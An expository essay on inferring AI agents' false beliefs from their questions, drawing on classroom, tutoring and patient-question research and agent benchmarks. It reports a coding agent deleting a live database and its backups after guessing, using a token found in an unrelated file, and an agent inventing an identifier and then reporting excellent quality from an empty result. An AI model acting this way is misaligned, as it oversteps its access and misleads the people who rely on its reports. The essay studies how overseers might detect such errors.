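# Reading an AI agent's questions as evidence of its false beliefs

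## What a question shows about the one who asks it

A question can show what its asker wrongly believes, even though it states nothing false. *Uncovering students’ misconceptions by assessment of their written questions* (Olde Bekkink, Donders and colleagues, 2016) prints a pathologist's correction beside this question from a medical student on a pathology course in the Netherlands: "How does an HPV virus implement its RNA in the cell's nucleus?" HPV, the human papillomavirus, is a DNA virus. Its DNA can become part of the cell's DNA, but RNA as such cannot, so the student's "how" has no true answer. The student would hardly have worded the question this way without believing that the virus carries RNA.

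An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its questions include requests to its user for clarification, web searches, lookups in files and databases, and sometimes requests to other agents. If a teacher can find a misconception in a student's question, an engineer might find one in an agent's question, perhaps before the agent acts on it. Evidence from classrooms, medicine, linguistics and experiments on language models supports parts of this idea, but nobody seems to have tested the whole of it on working agents.

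### Terms

An *agent query* is any request for information that an agent makes, whether to a person, a search engine, a tool or another agent. For example, an agent arranging a dinner makes a query when it looks up a restaurant's opening hours. If it asks the user "Is anyone in the party vegetarian?", that query is also a *clarifying question*, because it goes to the user and concerns what the user wants.

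An agent's *world model* is what it takes to be true about its task, its surroundings and the people involved, as far as its actions show this. A commuter who leaves home at 7:40 every morning to catch the 7:52 has a timetable in her world model, even if she couldn't recite it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents that question a simulated user before starting work, found that users can answer questions about behaviour they can observe but struggle with questions about the software's internal state. So an agent that asks a shop owner which function throws the error reveals something about what it thinks the shop owner knows.

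A *mistaken belief* is something false that the agent treats as true. A *knowledge gap* is something the agent does not know and makes no assumption about. Suppose the 7:52 train does not run on Sundays. A traveller who asks "Does the 7:52 run on Sundays?" has a gap. One who asks at the station on a Sunday, "Which platform does the 7:52 leave from?" has a mistaken belief. The pathologists who read the Dutch students' questions made the same distinction. They looked for presuppositions that conflicted with current science and attributed mere gaps to poor preparation. The difference matters because someone can ask about a gap but sees no reason to ask about a mistaken belief.

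The *presupposition* of a question is what it takes for granted. The platform question presupposes that the train runs. *Questions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes a stricter definition from Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, in which a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement's truth is logically necessary for the question to have a true answer. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. A reply that denies the presupposition ("It doesn't run on Sundays") is a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer to the question.

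That definition concerns questions, but an investigator wants to know about the asker. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1973), in *Presuppositions*, connects the two by arguing that presupposing is primarily something people do. Speakers presuppose something when they are disposed to talk as if they take its truth for granted and as if the listener recognises this. A sentence has a presupposition only in the derived sense that using it would normally be inappropriate unless the speaker made that assumption. In one of Stalnaker's examples, a stranger asks about Stalnaker's baby daughter, "how old is he?" The stranger only wants to know the child's age, but Stalnaker learns from the question that the stranger takes her for a boy.

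"Belief" needs a limit before anyone applies it to a machine. Here it means whatever the agent treats as true in what it does, which leaves open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense, a matter still in dispute, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes. A case from 2026 shows how much this thin sense can cover. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, whose software rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. Crane reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database along with its backups. The agent's later explanation, which TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes, was that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of a system in which engineers try out changes before customers see them. One might object that a guess is less than a belief. But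 the agent staked the database on it, and an observer who wants to prevent the next deletion needs no more than that. (The explanation itself deserves some caution. A model that accounts for its conduct afterwards is producing more text, and the text may not match whatever led to the deletion.)

### Three kinds of evidence in one question

Suppose a coding agent working on a company's systems asks its user, "Which of the two staging databases should I migrate first?" Migrating a database means moving it to a new structure or server. The company has only one staging database.

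The most direct evidence is what the agent takes for granted. "The two staging databases" fits the facts only if there are two. This is common for phrases with "the", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists among the expressions that presuppose the existence of what they describe. The word "first" implies that both databases are to be migrated, one after the other. An observer can write down each assumption and check it. The assumption that there are two databases is false, so the user cannot properly reply "this one" or "that one" and has to say that there is only one.

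Askers can also suggest a belief without committing themselves to it. *Pregnant Questions* (Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), a study of what mothers ask about pregnancy and infant care, compares "Which immunity injections can I skip for my baby?" with "Is it sufficient if my baby takes most immunity injections". Both questions suggest that parents may choose among vaccines, but the first parent assumes this, while the second only hints at it and could still take it back. Like the second parent, an agent that asked "Is there a second staging database I should migrate too?" would show only that it suspects there might be a second database, which is much weaker than believing there is one.

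A question also shows which possibilities the agent treats as open. The philosopher Charles Hamblin described a question as setting up a choice between the propositions that count as answers to it. In the staging query, the choice is between doing one database first and doing the other first. The agent therefore treats the order as unsettled, and the user as the person to settle it. The number of databases is not part of the choice. An agent that treated the number as open could have asked a different question about the same systems, such as "Is there one staging database or two?"

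When the agent names the possibilities it considers open, the names can also show how bad its mistake is. If it had written "staging or customer-main?", the user would have seen at once that it took the live database for a test copy. As written, the question leaves open whether the second database is a retired one still listed in an old configuration file, a counting error, or the live database under a misleading name. A counting error might do no harm, but if the agent migrates the live database, it will affect customers. The presupposition is false in all of these cases, so a user who spots it knows that something is wrong but not yet how much to worry.

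The third kind of evidence is what the agent does not ask. It did not ask whether the second database really is a staging database, or whether anyone had made a backup. An agent with doubts on these points would probably have raised them before it got to the order of work. The PocketOS agent's silence fits this pattern. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent found mismatched login details in staging and, instead of asking Crane what to do, went ahead with an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

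Silence is much the weakest of the three, though, because it has many innocent explanations. The agent may have already looked the answer up, or the user may have given it at the start. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write up the result, helps a little by sorting an agent's responses to a vague request into three classes: the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. In the second class, anyone can read the agent's assumption and correct it. Only in the third does an observer have nothing but the silence to go on, and even there the agent may have noticed the problem and left it out of its answer.

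### Why ask the questions rather than the agent

An agent asked to list its beliefs may leave out the ones it takes most for granted, as people tend to. Stalnaker makes this almost a rule of conversation, since on his account to assert something is to act as if one does *not* take it for granted. A colleague who announces "we have two staging databases" gives others a chance to dispute the number. If the colleague instead asks which of the two to migrate first, attention is on the order and the number goes unnoticed. Stalnaker says that people make such background assumptions "often unconsciously" and sometimes use them without noticing.

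The grammar of a question also helps an observer see what the asker assumes. The encyclopedia's entry on presupposition uses the sentence "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Anyone who says this is committed to two things, that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did it. Someone who asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" is still committed to the theft, but not to the knave's guilt, which is what they want to find out. The commitments that remain when a claim becomes a question are roughly those the speaker was not thinking of questioning.

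All this describes human conversation. Applying it to AI agents is an inference, though a reasonable one, because language models learned to ask questions from text that people wrote. The inference may fail in places. An agent doesn't run short of attention in quite the way people do, and an agent with a long written plan may have already written "two staging databases" several steps earlier, in which case the question adds little to the plan.

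Questions also don't reveal everything the asker assumes. In another of Stalnaker's examples, one person asks who will win the 1972 American election and the other answers "George McGovern". Both assume that Richard Nixon will be a candidate, though neither the question nor the answer requires it. An agent could hold a dozen false beliefs about a company's servers and never ask a question that depends on any of them.

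### One question, several causes

The main difficulty is that a question can have causes other than a false belief. In the staging query, the agent may have misread a file and come to believe in a second database. But perhaps the user wrote "our staging databases" in the original request, and the agent is keeping to the user's wording. Stalnaker allows that speakers may go along with something they know to be false in order to get on with the conversation. A presupposition therefore shows what a speaker is treating as true, but leaves some doubt about whether the speaker believes it.

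The agent may also want something other than the answer. Philosophers distinguish real questions, asked to get information, from exam questions, asked to have the listener display knowledge. An agent could ask which database comes first in order to test whether the user knows the system, or to get a reply that looks like permission to use a database it should not touch. In the last case, its world model may be perfectly accurate, and the concern is its goal.

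Habit is a more ordinary explanation, and probably a common one. Many companies keep two staging databases, and a model that has read many engineers' messages may produce the usual phrase without checking this company's system. Whether that amounts to a mistaken belief depends on what the agent does next. If it looks for the second database, it is treating the phrase as true.

Training and instructions affect whether an agent asks at all. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents deal with ambiguous tasks, instructed the agent to ask clarifying questions whenever a request was ambiguous or lacked critical details. A question from that agent may reflect the instruction as much as uncertainty. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method for training an agent to ask before answering. The trained agent did so on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set, more often than under any of the methods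 it was compared with. Some of those methods produced similar rates of asking but differed considerably in how well the agent judged when a question was needed. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to what it knows. The content of a question is better evidence, because an instruction to ask when in doubt explains why the agent asked but not why it worded the question as it did.

The same question can reflect different beliefs in different contexts. Srikanth and colleagues discuss the question "Should I push grandparents for flu shot and tdap?" (Tdap is a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough.) On its own, it might come from someone who doubts that the vaccines are safe or effective for old people. A reader who knows that a mother posted it to a web forum soon after giving birth would more likely conclude that she thinks unvaccinated grandparents could infect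 her baby. Someone who reads only one line of an agent's log may lack the same kind of context. The person checking the log can also be the one who is wrong, for instance if a colleague set up a second staging database last week and told only the agent.

Using an agent's questions as evidence therefore takes several stages. An investigator collects the questions, sorts them by purpose, and checks what each one assumes, then infers from the choice of question which beliefs and goals would have made it worth asking. Any suspicion that remains needs to be confirmed by some other means before it makes sense to use an automated monitor. The best evidence that the first steps can work comes from people, mostly students and patients.

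## How well students' and patients' questions reveal their misconceptions

### One question from each student

The student who asked about the RNA of HPV was taking a four-week pathology course in the second year of a bachelor's degree in Nijmegen. In the last week, which covered tumours, students could attend a two-hour session in groups of 12 to 15. Tutors invited each student to think of one extra question about how disease works, rather than about plain facts. The students wrote their questions down at the end, and nobody had to answer them. Olde Bekkink and colleagues had noticed illogical wording in such questions during an earlier study and wanted to know whether experts could find misconceptions in them.

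Of the 242 students who came, 221 wrote a question. The researchers excluded 30 questions copied from the course manual, three that made no sense and three by students who missed the exam, leaving 185. Two pathologists read these separately, without knowing the students' gender or degree programme. Where they disagreed, a third discussed the question with them until all three agreed. They were looking for presuppositions that conflict with current science, not for gaps in knowledge. Their working definition described such presuppositions as "illogical or unclear".

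By this definition, 20 of the 185 questions (11%) showed a misconception. One was "How do benign lesions of the uterine cervix influence tumour suppressor genes?" It assumes that benign lesions influence these genes, but a pathologist commented that the genes work normally in such lesions. Another question, "Can cancer form leukaemia as a metastasis?", is less clear-cut. A metastasis is a growth that has spread from a tumour elsewhere, whereas leukaemia does not come from a solid tumour and is spread through the body from the start. But the question has a true answer, "no", so under Belnap and Steel's strict definition it presupposes nothing false. The pathologists seem to have objected that the student thought it possible at all. A good teacher would notice that too, but it takes more judgement than checking a presupposition, and experts may disagree.

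They did judge differently. Before any discussion, the two pathologists gave the same verdict on 91% of the questions, which sounds like near-unanimity. But most of the questions were fine, and two people who each answer "fine" nine times out of ten will usually agree even if they never read the questions. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

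κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose each pathologist flagged one question in ten. By chance, both would pass a question 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would flag it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, close to the study's 0.51. The pathologists got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Under the same assumption, both of them flagged about ten questions, and about seventeen others were flagged by only one of them. When one expert saw a misconception, the other saw it too only a little more than half the time.

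The exam results give some reason to trust the pathologists' final agreed verdicts. On tumour pathology, students whose questions showed a misconception scored 5.0 on average on a ten-point scale, and the others scored 6.7. On the other three topics of the course, both groups averaged 6.9. So the flagged students had understood this topic less well but were not weaker in general, and the pathologists had identified them from a single sentence each. The pathologists' definition includes "unclear" presuppositions, but they probably weren't just flagging bad writers, who would have tended to do worse on the other topics as well. The two groups still overlapped a good deal, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.4 points, so quite a few flagged students must have outscored students whose questions raised no concern.

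The study's main weakness is that nobody asked the students what they believed. A student whose question looked fine may have held several misconceptions about tumours that it didn't touch. The 11% is therefore a share of questions, and it doesn't show how many misconceptions the pathologists missed or how many of the 20 were false alarms, such as clumsily worded questions from students who held no misconception. The researchers suggest having students answer their own questions, which would help identify false alarms and might reveal some of the missed misconceptions.

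All 20 flagged questions came from the 160 medical students and none from the 25 biomedical science students. If both groups had the same rate of misconceptions, there would be about a 1 in 28 chance of no flagged questions from the 25 biomedical students. The researchers suggest that the voluntary session may have attracted an unusual selection of students, or that the biomedical programme's greater emphasis on scientific questioning may explain the difference. The second explanation would be a problem for this method, because people with practice in wording questions may reveal less of what they wrongly believe.

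### What tutors learn from questions

A study of tutoring at Memphis State University gave a much less encouraging result. *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) analysed 44 sessions in which three graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates on difficult topics from a research methods course. Students asked roughly 21 questions in each 45- to 60-minute session. By comparison, *Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) estimates that a given student in a classroom asks about one question every nine hours.

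Judges sorted the students' questions by kind. A "deep-reasoning" question asks for causes, purposes, procedures or consequences, usually with "why", "how" or "what if". A "knowledge-deficit" question comes from a student who has noticed a gap or inconsistency. The researchers also graded the students' answers to the tutors' questions as complete, partial, vague or wrong. They compared the question types and answer grades with the students' exam scores. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

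| Measure | Correlation with exam score |
|---|---|
| Share of answers that were wrong, vague or missing | −0.52 |
| Share of questions that were deep-reasoning questions | 0.44 |
| Share of "no" replies to "Do you understand?" | 0.42 |
| Share of answers that were complete | 0.32 |
| Total number of questions | −0.22 |
| Share of questions that were knowledge-deficit questions | 0.15 |
| Share of "yes" replies to "Do you understand?" | 0.07 |

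Only the top three are statistically significant. Person and colleagues concluded that answers were the most reliable guide to a student's understanding and that the quality of questions was only a marginal one. The correlations alone only weakly support that ranking, since 0.52 and 0.44 are practically indistinguishable in a group of 27. But deep-reasoning questions also gave tutors little evidence because they made up only 22% of the total, or between four and five per session, whereas tutors could get an answer whenever they asked for one.

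Students' replies to "Do you understand?" were misleading. Such questions made up 35% of all the questions tutors asked. Students said yes 57% of the time and no 7% of the time, and otherwise did not reply. How often a student said yes was almost unrelated to exam scores, but students who said no more often tended to do better. Students with an A said yes less often (46%) than those with a B (62%) or a C (61%), although this pattern was only marginally significant. Good students may be better at noticing what they haven't understood. Students may also say yes to be polite, because "no" can sound like a complaint about the tutor's explanation.

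The number of questions was no better a guide. Weak students have more to ask about but notice less of it, and these tendencies may partly cancel out. In Graesser and Person's study, the correlation between exam scores and number of questions was −0.56 in the first half of the course and −0.12 in the second. The topics differed between the halves, so it's hard to say why the correlation changed.

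The problem with using these results against questions in general, however, is that the researchers graded answers on whether they were right, but the judges sorted questions only by kind. Nobody checked the questions for false beliefs, though some were obvious. One student was looking at a graph whose lines did not cross, even though the analysis had found a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depended on the other. The student said, "But I thought the lines had to intersect for the interaction to be significant?" The lines don't have to cross, and a tutor who heard this would know exactly what to correct, but the judges counted it only as a knowledge-deficit question, a kind whose frequency had no clear relation to exam scores.

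Students probably often asked questions that stated a belief and invited the tutor to correct it. One example from Graesser and Person is "Doesn't a factorial design have two independent variables?" They distinguish four reasons for asking questions. The most frequent was to check shared understanding, and 89% of the students' questions of that type sought confirmation of something the student already believed.

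### Questions about broken devices

Graesser's group later studied the content of people's questions, using everyday machines. Their experiments use a model called PREG, after *pregunta*, the Spanish word for "question". Its main idea is that people ask questions when something they read or see clashes with what they know, for example when they meet a contradiction, an obstacle or an event they can't explain. PREG represents the text and the reader's knowledge as two networks of parts, events and goals, joined by links such as "causes" and "enables". Questions should arise where the two networks don't match. Someone who understands a machine well should therefore ask about the few parts of the network that could explain a fault, while the questions of someone who doesn't will be scattered across the network.

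One of the machines was a cylinder lock. Inserting the key raises a row of pins, which frees the cylinder. Turning the key turns the cylinder, and a projecting piece called a cam then pulls the bolt back against a spring. If the key turns but the bolt doesn't move, "Is the cam turning?" is a good question, because a broken or disconnected cam would explain the fault. "Is it the right key?" is a poor one, because the wrong key would not have turned. Someone who asks it is treating as possible something the facts already rule out, though they may not have assumed anything false.

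Graesser, Olde and colleagues, in *Inferencias y preguntas en la comprensión de textos científicos*, gave 108 students illustrated explanations of six devices, including a lock, a toaster and a dishwasher. After each explanation, the students read about a breakdown. For three of the devices they then spent three minutes writing questions, and for the other three they wrote down their thoughts. Later they took a 36-item multiple-choice test on how the devices work. The share of a student's questions that pointed to a plausible fault correlated at 0.51 with the test score, but the number of questions had no significant relation to it. The share of written thoughts that pointed to a plausible fault had a somewhat weaker correlation, 0.38.

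The researchers also compared questions about the lock from 11 students who had scored high on a mechanical comprehension test and 11 who had scored low. The two groups asked about the same number of questions, averaging 7.0 per high scorer and 7.1 per low scorer. High scorers asked "Is the cam broken?" six times and low scorers asked it twice. Only high scorers asked how parts might be failing to act on each other, such as whether the cam was pulling the bolt back, while only low scorers asked what kind of lock it was or what the pins were for. High scorers also agreed more about what to ask. Of their questions, 70% were asked by two or more of them, compared with 35% for the low scorers.

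High scorers asked "Is it the right key?", the textbook example of a poor question, six times, and low scorers asked it five times. Perhaps people who are good at repairs like to rule out the obvious first. This question alone therefore doesn't show whether the asker understands locks. The difference between the groups appears only when all their questions are considered together.

Lu, Olde and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Differences in Reasoning about Broken Devices*, repeated the exercise with 40 students, who asked their questions aloud for 90 seconds while a device tracked their eye movements. Students who did better on the later test asked more questions about plausible faults (a correlation of 0.45) and looked more often at the parts that could be at fault (0.43). Reassuringly, a measure that doesn't depend on words gave much the same result. But students who scored high on openness,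 a personality trait that is supposed to capture creativity, asked 8.2 questions about plausible faults on average, against 5.5 for those who scored low. The gap between high and low scorers in general science was smaller (7.7 against 6.0). So a good set of questions may partly reflect a student's inventiveness, as well as their understanding of the machine.

### Why a breakdown helps

People can use a lock for years without knowing that it contains a cam. While it works, they have no reason to ask about its insides, and most of their questions will be about how to use it. Chin (2001), in *Learning in Science*, observed something similar among six eighth-graders during nine weeks of chemistry. Of their questions during practical work, 65% were about procedure and only 14% were what Chin calls "wonderment" questions, in which a student tries to explain or predict something, plan what to do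 next or make sense of something odd.

In one lesson, three boys used cabbage juice to test household liquids for acidity and asked each other questions such as how many drops to add. These questions gave no sign that the boys were confused. But when Chin asked why the liquids were changing colour, one said it was "chemicals mixing" and another that the chemicals were "just reacting". In another lesson, the boys had to work out for themselves how to separate salt from sand, and their questions were much more revealing. After they added water, one boy suggested that it had absorbed the salt. But after draining off the water, he asked where the salt had gone, so he was apparently not yet sure of his own explanation.

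When something breaks down, everyone has to think this way, because they can't go on until they use whatever understanding they have to form some idea of what is wrong. In the tutoring sessions, too, contradictions and puzzling facts prompted 79% of the knowledge-deficit questions, while obvious gaps, such as an unfamiliar term, prompted 17%.

A breakdown also makes the questions easier to judge. Only a few faults would let the key turn without moving the bolt, so the researchers could list them and compare each question with the list. Because every student read the same explanation and then faced the same fault, differences between their questions probably came from the students. In ordinary tutoring, by contrast, a student may ask a shallow question only because the tutor has just used an unfamiliar word.

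This explains much of why the studies seem to disagree. The pathologists and the device researchers judged the content of each question against facts they knew, and found a clear relation to understanding. The tutoring researchers counted questions and sorted them by kind, and found a weaker relation. Their measure of understanding was also less precise, because only 10% of the exam items contained material that the tutoring sessions had covered. In Nijmegen, the difference appeared only on the topic of the question, so the researchers might well have missed it if the test of tumour pathology had been a tenth of a larger exam.

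When researchers judged questions by content, the questions did about as well as answers did in the tutoring study (0.51 for the devices, 0.52 in absolute value for the answers). The comparison is rough because the tests and students were different, but it suggests that questions did poorly in Memphis more because of how researchers scored them than because of a weakness in questions themselves.

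A correlation of 0.5 is still modest, since it means the quality of students' questions accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their test scores. It also reflects how well a student understands a subject overall, but to correct a particular false belief, a teacher needs to know what that belief is. Only the pathologists tried to name the belief, and they often disagreed on whether there was one.

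### Patients' questions

Students in these experiments asked questions because a teacher or researcher wanted them to, and little depended on the answers. Patients usually ask because they need to know. *MedRedFlag*, by Sambara, Pu and colleagues, reports that patients' questions often unintentionally contain false assumptions. A safe reply then addresses the assumption before turning to what the patient needs, instead of answering the question as asked.

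Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) were concerned that existing tests of medical AI relied on exam questions and common web searches, so in *Cancer-Myth* they had three cancer physicians assess language models' answers to questions drawn from real patients. The answers were generally accurate, but the models often failed to recognise or address false presuppositions in the questions. The team then built a set of 585 patient questions that each contain a false presupposition.

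In one example from *Cancer-Myth*, someone's 70-year-old mother has just learned that she has lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Her companions have told her that she will get no treatment because the disease is advanced. The writer asks what the family should expect. The correction in the dataset is that even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. The final question looks harmless by itself, and a reader could take it as a request for a prognosis. The false belief is in the sentence before it, along with where it came from. (This question is one that somebody wrote for the collection, not a patient's own message.)

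Mistaken questions may also tend to follow other mistaken questions. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues collected questions that Google lists under "People Also Ask" for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States, and examined how the chance that a question is incorrect relates to the share of incorrect questions before it. A person's earlier questions might therefore make a doubtful assumption in a later one easier to interpret. Context helped in the same way with the mother's question about grandparents and vaccines that Srikanth and colleagues discuss.

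The medical studies are less useful for judging how accurately questions reveal misconceptions. The teams mainly wanted to test how well language models respond to questions with false assumptions, so they didn't need to measure what patients believe. The 585 cancer questions don't show how common such assumptions are among patients, because the team included only questions that had one. Patients also don't take an exam afterwards that could be used to check what their questions suggest they believe. The studies do show that people sincerely ask questions containing false assumptions, and that an expert can often write down both the assumption and its correction.

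### From people to agents

All of this evidence comes from people, but some of it should carry over well to AI agents. An engineer can judge an agent's queries as the pathologists did, by checking what each one assumes against the facts. Her job will often be easier, because she can look up whether a company has two staging databases, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether a student's question about leukaemia reveals a misconception or just curiosity. Two engineers should therefore agree more often than the two pathologists did, at least about queries that depend on checkable facts, but they may agree no better when an agent asks what its user wants.

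Agents also run into many breakdowns, such as failed commands and tests. Suppose an agent can read a table of customers but gets an error when it tries to change an entry. If it asks "Is the database server down?", it has overlooked that reading worked, much like a student who asks whether a key is the right one when it already turns in the lock. "Does this account have permission to write?" fits the facts better. The questions an agent asks right after an error are probably the best ones to read first. But capable people asked poor questions in the lock experiment too, so a single poor question shouldn't count for much. A series of questions that keep missing the likely causes would be more worrying.

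The tutoring results suggest some caution about asking an agent whether it has understood its task. When students said "yes", it was almost no evidence that they had understood. Language models may be better or worse than students at judging their own understanding, and the Memphis data can't show which, but there's no reason to assume their assurances are reliable.

Students keep quiet partly because they don't want to look ignorant or interrupt. Graesser and Person describe software in which asking was the only way to learn, and there the rate rose to about 135 questions an hour, so students plainly have more questions than they ask in class. An agent, by contrast, has no classmates to impress and can look things up with little effort. It may produce hundreds of queries in an afternoon, most of them as routine as the boys' questions about drops of cabbage juice, so an engineer is more likely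 to run short of interesting questions than of questions overall.

Fluency may matter most. A student has to build a question from what she understands, so her confusion can show in the wording. A language model has learned from a huge number of questions written by experts, so it may be able to ask what an expert would ask without an expert's understanding. The case of the biomedical students in Nijmegen slightly supports this, since their training in questioning may have helped them ask questions that showed no misconceptions. A well-worded question from an agent is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than one from a student.

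This should be a bigger problem for general knowledge than for local facts. A model that has read a lot of virology is unlikely to ask how HPV inserts its RNA. But its reading couldn't have taught it how many staging databases a particular company has. If it gets the number wrong, a well-phrased question can still reveal the mistake, for example by mentioning "the two staging databases".

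## Collecting an agent's questions and sorting them by purpose

### What to record

Suppose an agent asks which of two staging databases to migrate first, when there is only one. To find out why, an engineer has to know what the agent had read before it asked. For each question, she therefore needs the exact wording, what the agent had seen by then, what else it could have done, the answer it got and what it did next.

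The question's exact wording matters because a summary such as "asked about migration order" drops the word "two", which carries the agent's assumption. What the agent had seen before asking may show the source of that assumption, such as the user's own wording. The agent's next action shows whether it relied on the assumption, and the answer it received shows whether anyone had corrected the assumption by then.

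An agent with no way of contacting its user will never ask a clarifying question, whatever it believes. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents serve different kinds of user and allowed at most five questions per run, so an agent that had asked five could only guess after that. Its record of each run would suit an investigator well because it contains the dialogue, every tool call with its result, the final answer, the browser tabs left open and, for tasks that change something, the final state of the website.

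Reviewers should also avoid reading a query in light of what happened later, because someone who knows that a run ended badly can easily find doubt or carelessness in an innocent question. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents see pictures from the user's point of view and pick items on a website. Its reviewers read each run only up to the step at which the agent picked the item it kept. If the agent had never asked which item the user meant, the reviewers looked at the user's prepared reply only afterwards, to check the intended item.

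Finally, whoever collects the questions has to decide what counts as one. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with missing details, counts any explicit question or request to the user, even if nobody answers it. It leaves out searches, lookups, rhetorical questions and doubts that appear only in the agent's private reasoning. These rules work well for counting clarifying questions, but they are too narrow for finding mistaken beliefs, because a search or lookup can also rest on a false assumption.

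### Users, search engines, tools and other agents

Most studies count only questions to users, so we must rely largely on examples to compare these with an agent's other queries. Questions to users are the easiest to interpret because the agent can word them as it likes, and whole sentences keep the small words that carry presuppositions. But they are rare, and training affects them more than it affects most other queries.

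Agents can also word web searches however they like, but they often write strings of keywords, which lack the grammar that would show whether the agent is assuming something or checking it. For example, "Staging database 2 backup schedule" might come from an agent that believes there is a second database or from one that wants to see whether any document mentions it.

A tool lookup gives the agent almost no freedom in how it asks. The agent fills in a form, perhaps with a customer number and a date. The values it enters are evidence of its beliefs, but the form itself is not, because a programmer designed it. If the agent looks up customer 4417, it is treating 4417 as the number of the customer it wants.

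Questions to other agents can be as freely worded as questions to people, and may include more detail, because the other agent often starts with no knowledge of the task. But an agent that received its instructions from a second agent may repeat that agent's mistake word for word, so the engineer should trace the assumption back to where it first appears to find out whose belief it was.

### Four reasons for asking

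The judges who sorted the Memphis tutoring questions used a scheme by Graesser, Person and Huber that distinguishes four reasons for asking. Person and colleagues describe them as follows, and the agent examples are invented.

- **Knowledge deficit.** The asker has noticed a gap or contradiction in what it knows, has met an obstacle, or must choose between equally attractive options. An agent might ask, "What is the password for the staging database?"
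- **Common ground.** The asker checks that both sides believe the same thing: "The backup runs at two every night, doesn't it?"
- **Social coordination.** The asker wants someone to do something, or wants permission, or is negotiating: "Can I restart the server now?"
- **Conversation control.** The asker is greeting someone, getting their attention or changing the subject: "Shall we go back to the login page?"

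Common-ground questions are the most direct evidence of what an agent believes, because the agent more or less states the belief. Knowledge-deficit questions show what it considers open and, through their presuppositions, what it considers settled. Requests for permission are mainly about who may decide what, and questions that change the subject usually reveal little else. But a question's purpose alone doesn't determine what it reveals about the agent's beliefs. For example, "Can I delete the second staging database?" is a request for permission, but it also assumes that there is a second database.

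People can also ask the same question for different reasons. Person and colleagues use "Doesn't the dependent variable go on the y-axis?" as an example of a knowledge deficit that arises from a contradiction, and a page later they use "Doesn't the dependent variable go on the vertical axis?" as an example of common ground. A student might ask this out of puzzlement after seeing a graph drawn the other way, or for reassurance before drawing one. The judges therefore read every question in context, but in a check on four transcripts, two trained judges still chose the same reason only 78% of the time. When a question fitted several reasons, they gave priority to knowledge deficit and then to common ground. That rule would suit agents too, because it keeps the questions most likely to reveal a belief from being grouped with greetings and requests for permission.

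Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of the mixture in real use. The company analysed 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its coding agent, and listed common reasons why the agent stopped work:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice of approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
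| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Approval is social coordination, and vague requests and missing test results are knowledge deficits. The largest group is harder to place. An agent that offers three ways of fixing a bug may not know which one the user prefers, or it may know perfectly well which is best and want the user to take the decision. Either way, the list shows which fixes it thinks would work. (Claude itself did the sorting, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations to check it.)

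### How often agents ask

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it can partly detect its own uncertainty. But when researchers deliberately leave something out of a task, agents usually ask too few questions.

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone, on tasks where some missing details are in the user's history and others are known only to the user. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details it couldn't get any other way, and only 60% to 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate clarification phase raised the number of questions and the success rate, but lowered the share of questions that were necessary.

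Li, Cao and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs. Only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. A question about something the user has already said could be a sign that the agent misread the request, though the agent may just be cautious.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, measured whether agents know when not to act. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In the first task of each pair, the agent has what it needs and should act. The second task differs in one respect, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the first tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.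 When the change was a missing detail, models got both right in 34% to 69% of pairs.

A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered one. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

### What agents do instead of asking

An agent that doesn't ask for a missing detail often makes one up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, that analysed data from a simulated factory. When asked for quality problems at the bonding station, the agent invented a plausible identifier for the station, so its database query returned no rows. The agent concluded that there had been no failures and reported that quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the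 identifiers.

The agent never asked "What is the bonding station's identifier?", so its false assumption appeared in the database lookup instead of a question. The mistake was harder to notice there because a person could have replied that no station has that name, whereas the database returned nothing, which looked like good news.

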